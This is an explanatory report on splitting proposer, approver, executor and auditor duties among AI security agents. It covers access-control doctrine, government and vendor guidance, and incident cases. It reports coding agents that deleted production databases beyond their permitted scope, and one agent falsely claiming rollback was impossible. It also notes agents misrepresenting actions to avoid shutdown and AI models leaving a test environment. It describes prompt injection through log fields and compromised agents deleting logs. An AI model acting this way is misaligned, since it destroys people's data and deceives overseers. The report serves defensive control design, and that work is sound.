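# Segregation of duties when autonomous AI agents hold privileged defensive access

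## What is segregation of duties, and why do AI defenders strain it?

Segregation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that no one party can complete it alone. In an accounts department, the clerk who enters a new supplier does not also release that supplier's payments, and somebody else checks the monthly bank statement. A clerk then needs an accomplice to commit fraud, and a colleague can catch a mistyped account number. Computer security practitioners borrowed the rule, often calling it separation of duties, for the administrators who run an organisation's systems, because they can do at least as much damage as a clerk.

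Many organisations now give some of that administrative power to AI agents, which are language models that plan steps and use tools to carry them out. The agents' job is to stop attacks, which requires the power to lock accounts and take machines offline. It is unclear what segregation of duties means when the parties are software, perhaps copies of the same software.

### An incident at 2 a.m.

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a company's security operations centre, the team that watches its machines and accounts for signs of attack and responds to them, has no analyst at a desk at 2 a.m., and an AI agent is monitoring alone. Someone uses an administrator's credential to log in from a hosting provider that the company has never used, then opens remote sessions on one server after another. The agent concludes that the credential was stolen. It plans to disable the account and isolate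 the 40 servers that the account has accessed, which means cutting them off from the rest of the network.

Both steps are defensive actions, which stop an attack or repair the damage. Other examples are changing a firewall rule and replacing a secret key so that stolen copies stop working. Nearly all defensive actions require privileged access, meaning rights that ordinary users lack to change accounts, systems, security settings or records. In this story, the person using the administrator's credential and the agent both have such access.

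If the agent is right, it has removed an intruder before much harm is done. But the administrator may be travelling and running a planned migration through a rented machine. In that case, the company loses 40 servers mid-migration and locks out the only person who knows how to restore them. An attacker might want that outcome and try to provoke it.

A defensive response involves four duties, whoever performs them. The proposer requests an action, such as removing an account or taking servers off the network. The approver, which can be a person, another model or a fixed rule, decides whether the action may run. The executor holds the credentials and carries out approved actions. The auditor checks the record of these steps afterwards.

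Recording needs as much protection as the other three duties, although it looks clerical beside them. Vakulov (2026), in *Governing Non-Human Identities in Agentic Systems*, describes how an agent under an attacker's control could hide an intrusion by deleting every log entry from the past 24 hours containing a particular network address. Logs can be lost even when no one has taken control of the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, describes a hypothetical agent that installs software updates and has broad rights to write files. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and it does both because its permissions allow it.

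### What security agents do in late 2026

The 2 a.m. agent is close to current practice. According to Vakulov, agents in security operations already sort incoming alerts, connect evidence from different sources and trigger standard responses, including isolating machines and updating the response rules. An agent that can update those rules can change the basis for its own next action.

In July 2026 the security firm Blackpoint Cyber launched a product that closely resembles the story, an agent that looks for stolen credentials in Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts. The company says the agent can detect and contain an attack in as little as 21 seconds (Fairfield, 2026, *Blackpoint Cyber CEO Says New AI SOC Agent Marks Next Evolution*). For months before Blackpoint let the agent act, it could only make recommendations, and analysts compared each one with what they would have done themselves.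 Vendors have since begun selling agents in groups. On 1 December, Exaforce introduced personal teams of agents for security staff (SecurityInfoWatch, 2026, *Exaforce Launches ExaU Personal AI Agent Teams for Security Practitioners*).

The best figure for adoption across the field comes from a survey of 536 practitioners by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports that 78% actively use AI in their security strategy, up from 50% a year earlier, and that 39% use it for automated incident response. All the respondents worked for organisations that were adopting AI or planning to, so the 78% is probably higher than the share across the whole industry. Only 27% of the users described their deployment as mature and part of daily operations, and 7% described it as fully autonomous, with very little oversight.

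Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) reports that 14% of respondents let their AI act independently, including taking some remediation actions. Another 70% require a person's approval, and 13% let the AI only recommend. Darktrace sells AI security products, and the answers varied by role, with 18% of chief information security officers reporting high autonomy against 9% of threat analysts. The analysts work closer to the tools, so the lower number may be more accurate. By either figure, the 2 a.m. agent would need a person's approval to act at most organisations.

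These surveys measure agents' independence, but segregation of duties also depends on their authority. In *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, Zeltser (2026) separates an agent's authority (what it may do) from its autonomy (how independently it may do it). His example is an agent that removes phishing messages from staff mailboxes. It can safely read every mailbox, but one wrong deletion can permanently destroy a legitimate message, so reading and deleting call for separate decisions. The distinction also applies to Darktrace's 70%, because an agent instructed to ask a person first may still hold credentials that let it act without asking.

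Organizations also may not have written down who approves what. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports on another SANS survey, of 444 people working in security operations. It found that 79% use AI or machine-learning tools, 36% as part of a defined workflow and 43% without one.

Government advice is more cautious than the market. The five countries' guidance advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would hardly include disabling an administrator's account. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) is less restrictive in its guidance for defenders. It would allow autonomous actions that are narrow, reversible and approved in advance, but wants a person to approve any high-impact action.

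### Three strains on the rule

The most basic difficulty is that one agent can hold every role in a single run, the continuous work from first alert to closing note. For example, an agent reads an alert, queries the login history and concludes that the credential is stolen. It then calls the tool that disables accounts, calls the isolation tool 40 times, and writes a summary in the incident ticket. This sequence includes a proposal, an execution and a record, but the approval is at most a sentence in the agent's own reasoning. Instructing the agent to double-check before acting would still leave no second party to approve the action.

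When people did this work, duties were partly divided by default. The analyst who spotted an intrusion often lacked the rights to shut down a server and had to call someone who had them. Agents tend not to need that second person because, as Bromiley notes, they inherit the permissions of the users and service accounts behind them (a service account belongs to a program rather than a person). Vakulov cites reports that 90% of agents have broader permissions than they need, but he does not identify the reports.

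The five countries' guidance describes a scenario in a finance department. A company puts one agent in charge of approving procurement and communicating with suppliers, and gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's privileges, and then changes contracts and approves payments without setting off any alerts. The logs look normal because every entry carries the identity of a trusted agent. The same thing could happen in a security team, with firewall rules in place of payments. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also caution that controls designed for people do not always carry over to agents. This seems to be an example, since the audit trail correctly identifies which account acted but does not help detect the attacker.

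Suppose the company adds a second agent as approver, with its own account, its own credentials and instructions to refuse anything doubtful. Both agents use the same model, so they may make the same mistakes even though their access rights are separate. If that model tends to treat a login from an unfamiliar hosting provider as theft, and to overlook the calendar of planned maintenance, it will tend to do so in both jobs.

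Deliberate deception that fools the proposer may also fool an approver built on the same model. According to the five countries' guidance, agents inherit the weaknesses of their underlying language model, including prompt injection, in which an agent reads material containing hidden instructions and follows them. An intruder controls some of the text that ends up in logs, such as the name that a connecting device gives for itself. That name could be a sentence stating that the response team has already confirmed the 40 servers as compromised and wants them isolated. Microsoft's *Autonomous AI Cyberattacks*, a November 2026 post on the company's community site, warns that text hidden in a log field must never become an order to isolate a device or disable an identity.

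The chance that two copies of a model will make the same mistake has to be measured. Human colleagues share training and habits too, so two accountants from the same firm can't be expected to err independently either. But the second person also has separate interests, including a job to lose, and it is hard to say what would replace those interests between two copies of a model.

A human approver would avoid the shared model, but attacks can move faster than a person can approve. The usual measure of attack speed is breakout time, the interval between an intruder's first access and the first move to another machine. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, reported in its *Global Threat Report* that criminal intruders averaged 29 minutes in 2025. It called this 65% faster than the year before, which implies about 48 minutes in 2024. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds, and in one intrusion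 data theft began within four minutes. The company's *Threat Hunting Report*, published in August (CrowdStrike, 2026), describes a criminal group that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes.

CrowdStrike has a commercial interest in alarming its readers, and record times are a poor guide to typical intrusions. A person still has a chance against the average intruder, because an on-call analyst who takes ten minutes to wake up, log in and read the evidence has 19 of the 29 minutes left. The five-minute group would have the data before the analyst was ready to act, and even Blackpoint's agent would have to be near its fastest to stop the 27-second intruder. Automation may make such fast attacks more common. The Microsoft post relays a finding by Google's threat intelligence group that attackers were using language models to find and exploit weaknesses with no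 person involved. The group also found that many of these automated attacks give up stealth for speed and leave recognisable traces, which helps defenders.

Removing the human approver means relying on AI judgement that practitioners do not much trust. When Bromiley's respondents selected the kinds of decision in which they were confident of AI without human involvement, 37% chose incident response. Only 30% chose confirming that a threat is real, the judgement on which the 2 a.m. case depends. About two-thirds said that an AI security tool had misled their team at least once in the past year. Waiting for a human approver and acting without one therefore both carry risks, and which risk is greater depends on the action.

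### Four kinds of separateness

To say that a proposer and an approver are separate can mean at least four things.

- Separateness of account: the two parties act under different identities, each with its own credentials and permissions.
- Separateness of model family: the two parties run on models from different families, a family being the models from one developer that share training data, methods or weights.
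- Separateness of evidence source: the two parties learn the facts from different logs, sensors or databases.
- Separateness of the people in charge: different people configure, instruct and can switch off each party.

An arrangement can have any of these without the others. In the 2 a.m. case, the company's second agent, the approver, has its own account but shares everything else with the proposer. If the company only moved the approver to another developer's model, it would still read the same login records as the proposer, including whatever the intruder wrote there. The company could instead keep the model and have the approver check the travel bookings and the maintenance calendar, which would show whether the administrator had a reason to be online. If one engineer maintains both agents, that engineer, or anyone who steals the engineer's password, can rewrite the instructions of both,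 even if their models and evidence differ. When the approver is a fixed rule, there is no second model to compare, but it still matters who writes the rule and where it gets its facts.

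## What do the doctrine and current rules require?

Clerks divided duties long before computers. Italian merchants practised double-entry bookkeeping by the fourteenth century. It records each transaction in two accounts, so a mistake in one creates a mismatch with the other, but a dishonest clerk who keeps both accounts can still make them agree. Victorian auditors therefore wanted different people to handle different parts of the books, an arrangement they called internal check. Lawrence Dicksee, whose manual *Auditing* appeared in 1892, held that a proper system of internal check could spare the auditor much detailed work.

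### From two keys to certified procedures

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) brought the idea into computer security in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, as one of eight design principles. They called it separation of privilege. Where feasible, a lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, because different parties can hold the keys and no single accident, deception or breach of trust is then enough to open it. Their examples were bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only when two people give the correct command. The principle already allowed the parties holding the keys to be programs as well as people.

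In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, Clark and Wilson (1987) built a fuller model from accounting practice. They argued that businesses worry more about improper changes to data than about leaks. In their model, users can change important data only through approved procedures, such as one that records an invoice. The system keeps a list of which user may run which procedure on which data.

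Someone has to certify that each procedure does what it should and that the list of who may run which procedures keeps duties separate. Clark and Wilson barred whoever certifies a procedure from running it. A programmer with both rights could write a payment procedure with a hidden flaw, certify it, and use it to pay himself.

The close equivalent for security teams is the response playbook, a stored set of steps for handling one kind of alert. Under the Clark–Wilson model, an agent that runs a playbook could not also edit it. The agents Vakulov describes, which both trigger standard responses and update the response rules, would break the model's most basic restriction.

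Two more of its requirements matter for agents. Every procedure must write to a log that users can add to but not alter, and any procedure that takes in outside data must convert it to a valid form or reject it. Meeting the second requirement would rule out prompt injection, but certifying that a language model meets it would mean showing in advance that the model handles every possible input properly, which nobody can do yet.

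### Static and dynamic separation

Under static separation, no one may hold two conflicting roles. An analyst who can propose isolating a server can never approve an isolation. Under dynamic separation, a person may hold both roles but may not use both on the same item. Two analysts on a night shift could then approve each other's proposals but not their own.

Static separation is easier to check, because a list of permissions shows whether anyone holds both roles. Dynamic separation needs a reliable history of who did what to each item, but it suits small teams because two people can each hold both roles.

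With agents, the dynamic rule depends heavily on what counts as "the same item" and "the same party". The American standard for role-based access control, INCITS 359, defines dynamic separation by session, so a user may not activate both roles in one session. Many agent platforms start a new session for each task, and the session rule would then permit an agent to propose an isolation in one session and approve it in the next. A rule tied to the item would stop this, provided the system recognises both sessions as belonging to the same agent.

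### Counting parties

Li, Tripunitara and Bizri (2007), in *On Mutually Exclusive Roles and Separation-of-Duty*, stated the rule for any number of parties. Let P be the set of permissions that a task needs, and let perm(u) be the permissions that party u holds. For a chosen number k, the rule is:

*For every set S of parties with |S| < k, the union of perm(u) over all u in S does not contain P.*

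The rule requires that no group of fewer than k parties hold everything the task needs. Ordinary segregation of duties is the case k = 2. With k = 3, two accomplices would still lack something. The three researchers also proved that checking the rule is computationally hard in general (coNP-complete), but a security team with 12 agents has only 4,096 possible groups, and a computer can check them all.

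Suppose a company splits four permissions for isolating servers among four agents:

- The triage agent can request an isolation.
- The review agent can approve one.
- The response agent can run one, and can also request one, because engineers wanted it to follow up on its own findings.
- The audit agent can sign off the record afterwards.

Three of the company's four agents can complete the whole task. The response agent requests and runs the isolation, the review agent approves it, and the audit agent signs it off. No two agents can complete it, because each of these three holds a permission that no other agent has. The rule therefore holds for k = 3 and fails for k = 4.

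If the triage, review and response agents run on one model and the audit agent runs on another, and agents that share a model count as one party, then there are two parties and the rule holds only for k = 2. Even this overstates the separation, because the server goes offline when the isolation runs, before the sign-off. If P contains only the three permissions needed to cause the outage, a single party holds all of them.

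| How the company counts | Fewest parties that can isolate a server | Fewest that can isolate it and sign off the record |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent is a party | 2 | 3 |
| By model, with only the audit agent on a second model | 1 | 2 |
| By model, with the review and audit agents on a second model | 2 | 2 |
| By model, with all four agents on one model | 1 | 1 |

If the review agent moves to the second model, no single model can cause the outage, but the second model then approves isolations and later judges whether those approvals were sound. Replacing the review agent with a person would avoid this and raise the last figure to 3.

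Counting by model is a worst-case convention, because two copies with different instructions and evidence will not make every mistake together. However, models from different developers will sometimes make the same mistake. The company could just as reasonably count by administrator, in which case every figure in the table becomes 1 if one engineer can rewrite the instructions of all four agents.

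### Permissions that combine through influence

The k-party rule counts only the permissions a party holds directly. An agent may also be able to use another agent's permissions indirectly, for instance by writing something that the other agent reads. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) presents a method for finding such combinations of permissions at the design stage.

Parisel arranges an organisation's resources in a tree, with the whole company at the top and divisions, departments and teams beneath. The distance between two resources is 2^−(2D+1), where D is the depth of the lowest branch that contains both, counting the top as 0. Resources in different divisions are 1/2 apart, those in different departments of one division 1/8, those in different teams of one department 1/32, and those within one team 1/128. A multiplier between 1 and 2 then increases the distance for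 sensitive resources.

In this model, one agent can influence another if it can write to a place the other reads, or if the two can message each other. The strength of influence through a shared resource is the greatest distance between anything the first agent can write and anything the second can read. The strength of influence through messaging is the greatest distance between any of their permitted actions. The security team picks a threshold and keeps the links whose strength meets it. An agent's effective autonomy is its own permissions plus those of every agent it can reach through a chain of these links.

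The analysis flags a pair of agents for review in any of these cases:

- An approver can influence the agent whose access it approves.
- An agent that wants access can influence its approver.
- A chain of influence gives an agent reach into areas that company policy keeps apart.

In Parisel's worked example, a requesting agent puts evidence in a review queue, and a deciding agent reads the queue and then releases or withholds access. The requester can write a market-risk report in finance, and the decider can read a deployment policy in engineering. The distance between those resources is 1/8, which is multiplied by 1.75 to give 0.219, a value that just meets the example's threshold. Neither agent's reach exceeds the example's per-agent limit of 0.5, so reviewing each agent's reach alone would pass both. The analysis flags the pair because the requester can shape the decision about its own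 request.

Almost any approver would be in the same position, because an approver has to read the proposal. A flag is therefore a reason to check how much the approver relies on what the proposer writes, and Parisel presents the method as a way to find configurations that need review. The method could also miss some pairs of agents. Two agents confined to one team's resources have a distance of at most 2/128 (about 0.016), so the example's threshold would drop the link between them. An agent that can isolate any machine in the company would have a much wider span.

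The method has larger gaps for defensive work. It doesn't account for shared models, so two copies of the same model count as unconnected if they have no common resource or message channel. The sensitivity labels cover confidentiality and integrity but not availability, which the company loses when an agent wrongly isolates 40 servers. The distance between reading a record and deleting it is also zero, because both actions concern the same resource. Parisel acknowledges the last two limits and tests the method only on an invented organisation.

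### What NIST SP 800-53 requires

The most influential written version of the rule is in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, usually called SP 800-53, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). US federal agencies have to use this catalogue of controls, and many companies choose to.

NIST's main control on segregation of duties is AC-5, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-5 Separation Of Duties*. It requires an organisation to identify and document the duties that must be kept separate, then define access rights to support this. AC-5 applies by default to systems where a failure would do moderate or severe harm. The organisation chooses which duties to separate, so it could formally comply while overlooking its AI agents.

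In its accompanying discussion, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, NIST says that security staff who administer access control should not also administer audit functions. An agent that can disable accounts should therefore have no control over the logs. NIST also notes that violations can span several systems, so organisations have to consider their systems as a whole. Guidance from the Missouri Office of Administration, based on the same catalogue, gives examples of work that different people should do, such as development, testing, administration, IT security and provisioning (setting up accounts and access).

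AC-5 concerns standing duties. For particular actions, SP 800-53 offers dual authorisation, also known as two-person control, through several enhancements. One covers the wiping of storage media, and these four bear more directly on a security team's work:

- **Commands, AC-3(2):** two people must approve the privileged commands that the organisation names.
- **System changes, CM-5(4):** two qualified people must approve and implement changes to the components that the organisation names.
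- **Audit records, AU-9(5):** two people must approve the movement or deletion of chosen records.
- **Backups, CP-9(7):** two people must approve the deletion or destruction of chosen backups.

NIST includes none of the four controls in its standard baselines, so they bind only organisations that select them. Those organisations can also choose the scope of each control. Tenable's *Dual Authorization*, which records an earlier edition, shows that the audit control can cover moving records, deleting them or both, and can differ between types of record.

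AC-3(2), as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, requires "the approval of two authorized individuals". On a plain reading, two agents that approve each other's commands do not meet this requirement, even if they run on different models, and neither does an agent with one human approver. A company that names "disable an administrator's account" as a dual-authorisation command would therefore need two people available at any hour to approve it.

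NIST used to say that organisations do not require dual authorisation when public or environmental safety needs an immediate response, and the security company Tenable still carries that wording. NIST now tells organisations to consider the risk of dual authorisation in such cases. Replacing the exemption with a judgement seems right for defensive actions, because isolating a hospital's servers at once might protect patients from an attacker but might also cut doctors off from patient records.

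### What a small team may do instead

A team of three cannot staff four roles around the clock. When an organisation cannot meet a baseline control, NIST lets it use other measures that give comparable protection, called compensating controls. The organisation must record its reasons for the substitution and accept the remaining risk. The international standard ISO/IEC 27002 (2022) notes that small organisations can find segregation difficult, and suggests monitoring, audit trails and management supervision instead.

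In a small accounts office, the owner might open the bank statements personally and make the bookkeeper take two weeks' holiday, so that whoever fills in would notice irregular entries. A small security team might similarly send the agent's log to a manager outside the team who reads it each morning and has no rights on the systems the agent can access.

Such review comes after the action, so it works reasonably well for an isolation that the team can undo in minutes but badly for the deletion of a backup. Agents also weaken the usual excuse for not splitting duties, which is a lack of staff. Another agent with its own account costs far less than another employee, so even a team of three can separate access rights. It is harder to ensure that the extra agent acts as a separate party in practice.

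### Assumptions about people

Splitting duties works among employees partly because people face several obstacles to collusion, which the rules rarely mention. According to the Missouri Office of Administration, separation limits what a person can do maliciously "without collusion", so the protection is only as strong as those obstacles.

Segregation of duties assumes that employees have separate interests. A colleague who approves a clerk's fraudulent payment gains nothing unless the clerk shares the money. AI agents have no pay or career, and their aims come from training and instructions. A company can recreate some of the opposition between employees by instructing the approving agent to look for reasons to refuse, but this does not remove the weaknesses that copies of one model share, so the assumption holds only in part for AI agents.

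Fear of punishment carries over to AI agents even less well. Nobody knows how to dismiss or prosecute an agent in a way that would deter it. Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommends giving agents trust scores and lowering them after odd behaviour. This limits later damage but gives little reason to expect better conduct beforehand. The same guidance warns that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down, so threatening it could encourage concealment. Deterrence still works on the people responsible for an agent, if the company has named them.

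Collusion is also difficult and risky for people. A clerk has to find a willing colleague, reveal the plan and trust the colleague to keep quiet. Agents can exchange messages instantly, and two copies of a model can reach the same wrong answer without communicating. Experiments are needed to show how often agents collude, but the standard remedies already look weaker. NIST suggests rotating dual-authorisation duties, and Clark and Wilson suggested choosing people at random so that accomplices could end up working together only by chance. Both remedies depend on the replacement being a different person, and swapping one copy of a model for another changes little beyond the account name.

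Limits on access do not depend on these assumptions. An agent that cannot obtain the credential for disabling accounts cannot disable an account, whatever its aims, so separate permissions are still useful even when every agent runs on the same model.

### Current guidance for agents

The most detailed government advice is the guidance on agentic AI published on 1 May 2026 by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, including the US National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Under the guidance, each agent should have its own identity, backed by its own keys or certificates, and systems should refuse any agent missing from a trusted register. The guidance explicitly mentions separation of duties and suggests the roles of Orchestrator, Reader and Actuator, with clear boundaries and delegations that expire.

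None of those three titles belongs to an approver or an auditor. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners address approval in a separate recommendation. Several agents should approve a moderate-stakes action, and a high-stakes action also needs a person's approval. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide when a person must approve. Agents should not change their own privileges or have write access to logs, and any request to delete logs should wait for a person.

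The guidance also advises using agents only for low-risk tasks, yet it includes a procedure for high-stakes ones, most likely because the agencies expect organisations to use agents for riskier tasks than advised. In July, after OpenAI's models left a test environment and entered another company's systems, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the call for human approval of high-impact actions and added that organisations should be able to reverse AI-driven actions where necessary.

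Microsoft's July 2026 advice on agent permissions focuses on identity. It says every agent should have a dedicated identity, a stated purpose and a named human owner responsible for approvals and incidents. Where a workflow both gathers evidence and repairs problems, Microsoft recommends separate roles or tools for reading and writing. Deletions, exports and privilege changes should need an extra approval. Other systems should recheck the agent's rights at every call, and higher privileges should expire when the task ends.

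This advice would stop an agent from acquiring write access by accident, which Microsoft says is a common failure. But one agent could still hold the reading role and then the writing role, and under the k-party rule it would count as a single party. Only the extra approval involves a second party. Microsoft also recommends tools that analyse permissions in aggregate, because roles that are reasonable separately can be dangerous in combination. Parisel's method is a formal attempt at this kind of analysis.

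AWS, Amazon's cloud business, gives more exact guidance on approval. Its *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* lets agents read without approval, requires one reviewer for low-risk changes, and calls for stricter approval of riskier ones, such as deleting data. Stricter approval may involve several reviewers or a separate communication channel. This is more demanding than the five countries' scheme, in which agents alone can approve moderate-stakes actions.

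AWS also says that a language model should not make the final decision on how risky a request is if it reads the same untrusted content as the request, because an attacker could write text that makes the model rate a dangerous action as harmless. Fixed rules should set the risk tier, with the model's rating as an optional input that the rules recheck. Reviewers should see the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the likely consequences. If nobody answers in time, the system should try another reviewer or fall back to a safe default, typically blocking the action. That default is sensible for a payment, but blocking the 2 a.m. isolation leaves the intruder inside.

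The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, also relies on fixed rules. Its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* for 2026 recommends checking every sensitive tool call against a policy written as code and capping the damage that one fault can cause. The approver is then ordinary software, so the Clark–Wilson question of who may edit the policy becomes central.

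The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority asks for identity management that tracks each agent and for human approval at defined checkpoints. High-stakes actions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and user-defined limits trigger these checkpoints.

In 2026 NIST launched an initiative on standards for AI agents, and its cybersecurity centre began to examine how identification and authorisation should apply to them. By mid-2026 NIST was also planning reports that adapt the SP 800-53 controls to AI systems. Until NIST decides whether an agent can count as one of the "individuals or roles" in AC-5, each organisation has to decide for itself.

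| Guidance | Separate identity for each agent | Separate approver | Human approval | Different model for the approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Yes | Yes, several agents for moderate stakes | Yes, for high stakes | Not requested |
| Microsoft | Yes, with a named owner | An extra approval for high-impact actions | Implied, since a person owns approvals | Not requested |
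| AWS, human-approval practice | Not covered in this practice | Yes | Yes, for any change to data or systems | Not requested |

The last column matters most for the five countries' scheme, because only that scheme lets agents approve an action with no person involved. A company could satisfy the recommendation by having three copies of one model, each with its own identity, approve a moderate-stakes firewall change, even though they would count as a single party if parties were counted by model.

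## What has gone wrong when one party could act alone?

In most of the best-known failures of privileged access, one account or agent could do something destructive without anyone else's approval. The main exception is CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024, because an automated approver had checked the file and passed it. Most of the cases also involved weaknesses that a second approver would not have fixed, such as access far wider than the job required.

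### An administrator who could copy secrets

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor working as a system administrator for the US National Security Agency (NSA) in Hawaii, copied a large collection of classified documents and gave it to journalists. His job included moving large amounts of data between the agency's systems, and administrators' passwords let them bypass many of the protections. He could choose, copy and take away files without anyone else's agreement. Rappler reported that General Keith Alexander, then the NSA's director, said no red flags went up.

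The harm from the leak is hard to measure in money. Unlike a wiped laptop, which can be restored from a backup, a published document can't be made secret again, so only a control that acted before the documents left the agency could have prevented the harm. Alexander said the agency would start tracking what its administrators did and took. Such tracking might have identified Snowden sooner, but it would have stopped him only if someone had been monitoring it at the time.

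The NSA also announced a "two-man rule". *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier, quotes a version under which an administrator could access or move key information only with another administrator present. The agency locked the server rooms and required a team of two to enter. Alexander warned that the change would take time because the agency had about 15,000 sites to fix. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA to implement 'two-man rule' in wake of Snowden leak* describes the rule a little differently, as requiring a second person to approve any attempt to access sensitive information.

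The two versions give different protection because someone in the room can see what a colleague is doing, while someone who approves a request may see only the request. Because Snowden's ordinary work included large transfers, a colleague could have approved one of his requests in good faith. The rule would probably have stopped him only if the second administrator understood what each transfer was for. An approver that reads an AI agent's proposal is in the weaker position of someone who may see only the request.

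Excess privilege was a separate problem. Alexander told a congressional committee that the NSA had at least 1,000 system administrators, a growing number of them contractors, according to Route Fifty's *Can the two-man rule foil insider threats?* (2013). ITPro's *NSA to axe 90 per cent of system administrators* reported that he later announced a plan to cut the number by about 90%, largely through automation. Schneier preferred this remedy in *Protecting Against Leakers*. He argued that two-person control can double personnel costs and that the best defence is to have fewer trusted people.

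The cost argument is weaker for AI agents, but the access problem remains. Software that automates an administrator's work gets the administrator's access, so it needs its own limits.

### A management console that could wipe every device

On 11 March 2026, attackers disrupted the global Microsoft systems of Stryker, an American medical device maker. McCann (2026), in *Stryker Cyberattackers Used Microsoft Intune to Wipe Thousands of Devices*, cites an unnamed source who said the attackers wiped thousands of devices through Intune, the Microsoft console administrators use to manage a company's laptops and phones. A group called Handala claimed responsibility and said it had wiped more than 200,000 systems and stolen about 50 terabytes of data. Stryker found no sign of data theft, which casts some doubt on the 200,000 figure as well.

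The attack halted order processing, manufacturing and shipping, according to TechNadu's *CISA Urges Organizations to Harden Endpoint Management Systems After Cyberattack*. The attackers apparently used remote wiping, a legitimate defensive feature that security teams use to protect the data on a lost or stolen phone. Anyone who controlled a sufficiently powerful administrator account could request, approve and run a wipe.

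A week after the attack, CISA (2026) urged organisations to make three changes to Intune and similar software:

- Give each administrative role only the permissions it needs, including limits on which users and devices it can affect.
- Require a form of login that resists phishing.
- Require a second administrative account to approve high-impact changes, such as wiping devices, running scripts or altering administrators' roles.

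The law firm Mishcon de Reya argues that the last of these would have significantly constrained the attackers' ability to order a mass wipe in one action. That seems right if they controlled only one administrator's account. The advice also covers changes to roles, which matters because an attacker with one stolen account might otherwise create a second administrator account and use it to approve the wipe.

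CISA calls only for a second account, while NIST's dual-authorisation control requires two individuals. One engineer with two accounts, or an attacker who stole two, could therefore pass the software's check. Limits on each role are more useful against stolen accounts, because an account that can wipe only the phones in one office cannot stop a factory on another continent. Moving the logs out of the attackers' reach would have helped investigators, but it would not have saved any devices.

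Microsoft published similar advice. It wants organisations to stop relying on "trusted administrators" and build the protection into the administrative system, according to TechTarget's *CISA urges companies to bolster Microsoft Intune systems after Stryker cyberattack*.

### An approver that passed a faulty file

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor runs deep inside Windows, where it can watch for attacks but a fault can crash the whole machine. The company regularly sends the sensor small files describing new kinds of suspicious behaviour. A program called the Content Validator checks each file before release, so one party writes the file and another approves it, as segregation of duties requires.

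On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike released a faulty file that its validator had passed. The file crashed millions of Windows devices (The Hacker News, 2024). Ten days later about 99% of the sensors were back online, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

The validator checked the file against 21 inputs, but the part of the sensor that interprets such files received only 20. The new file needed a specific value in the 21st field, so the interpreter tried to read memory beyond the end of its list, and Windows crashed. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike: Content validation bug led to global outage* quotes CrowdStrike's admission that it had no test for this situation.

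CrowdStrike said in its preliminary report that it had gone ahead because the new type of file had passed a stress test in March, four earlier files of that type had worked properly, and it trusted its validator. This was real evidence, but none of it covered the condition that caused the crash.

This was a false approval, in which the validator passed a file it should have stopped. A second copy of the validator would have made the same mistake, and a person who read only the validator's result would probably have approved the file too. An approver that tested the file on a real Windows machine could have caught the fault, because the test would have provided evidence independent of the validator.

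The rollout was also at fault, because releasing the file to a few machines first would have limited the damage whatever the reason for the validator's mistake. After the outage, CrowdStrike added further deployment stages and acceptance checks. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* describes these stages as rings, each meant to reveal problems before a file reaches more machines.

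Releasing a file in stages takes time, which matters when the file protects against an attack already under way. Similarly, the 2 a.m. agent could isolate five of the 40 servers and check that nothing important had stopped before continuing, but the intruder would have longer to use the other 35.

### Coding agents with production access

The clearest cases of one agent holding several duties involve AI agents that write software. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of a community for software companies, was testing an agent on the programming platform Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The project was under a freeze meant to prevent any changes to live systems.

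The freeze evidently did not take away the agent's ability to change the database. The agent planned and carried out the deletion with no approval but its own. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* quotes Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, as writing that an agent in development had deleted production data, which "should never be possible". Separate credentials for development and production would have made it impossible for that agent to delete the data, whereas a more strongly worded instruction would not have changed its access.

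The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback could not recover the data. He tried one anyway and got the data back, according to the software writer Jack Vanlightly. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback feature that covered database changes. The lasting damage was therefore much smaller than it first appeared. But a reviewer who relied on the agent's account would have believed the data was gone, which is a good reason to keep the auditor's evidence independent of the executor.

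PointGuard AI's *AI Agent Deletes Production Database in Nine Seconds and Apologizes* summarises an incident that Jer Crane, founder of the software company PocketOS, disclosed in April 2026. A coding agent in the Cursor programming tool, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, met an obstacle while working on a test version of the company's system. It decided to delete a storage volume and did so with an access token that someone had created for managing internet domains. The deletion took nine seconds and destroyed the production database along with the backups stored at the same level.

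PointGuard AI sells security products for AI, and the account comes from the affected company, so some details may be incomplete. According to that account, the agent proposed, approved and executed the deletion, using a token that could delete both the data and its backups. The hosting service required no confirmation, and an auditor reading the log would have had nine seconds to react. Requiring an approval that the agent could not give itself would have interrupted the deletion. Keeping the backups under another credential would have preserved them even if someone had approved the deletion by mistake.

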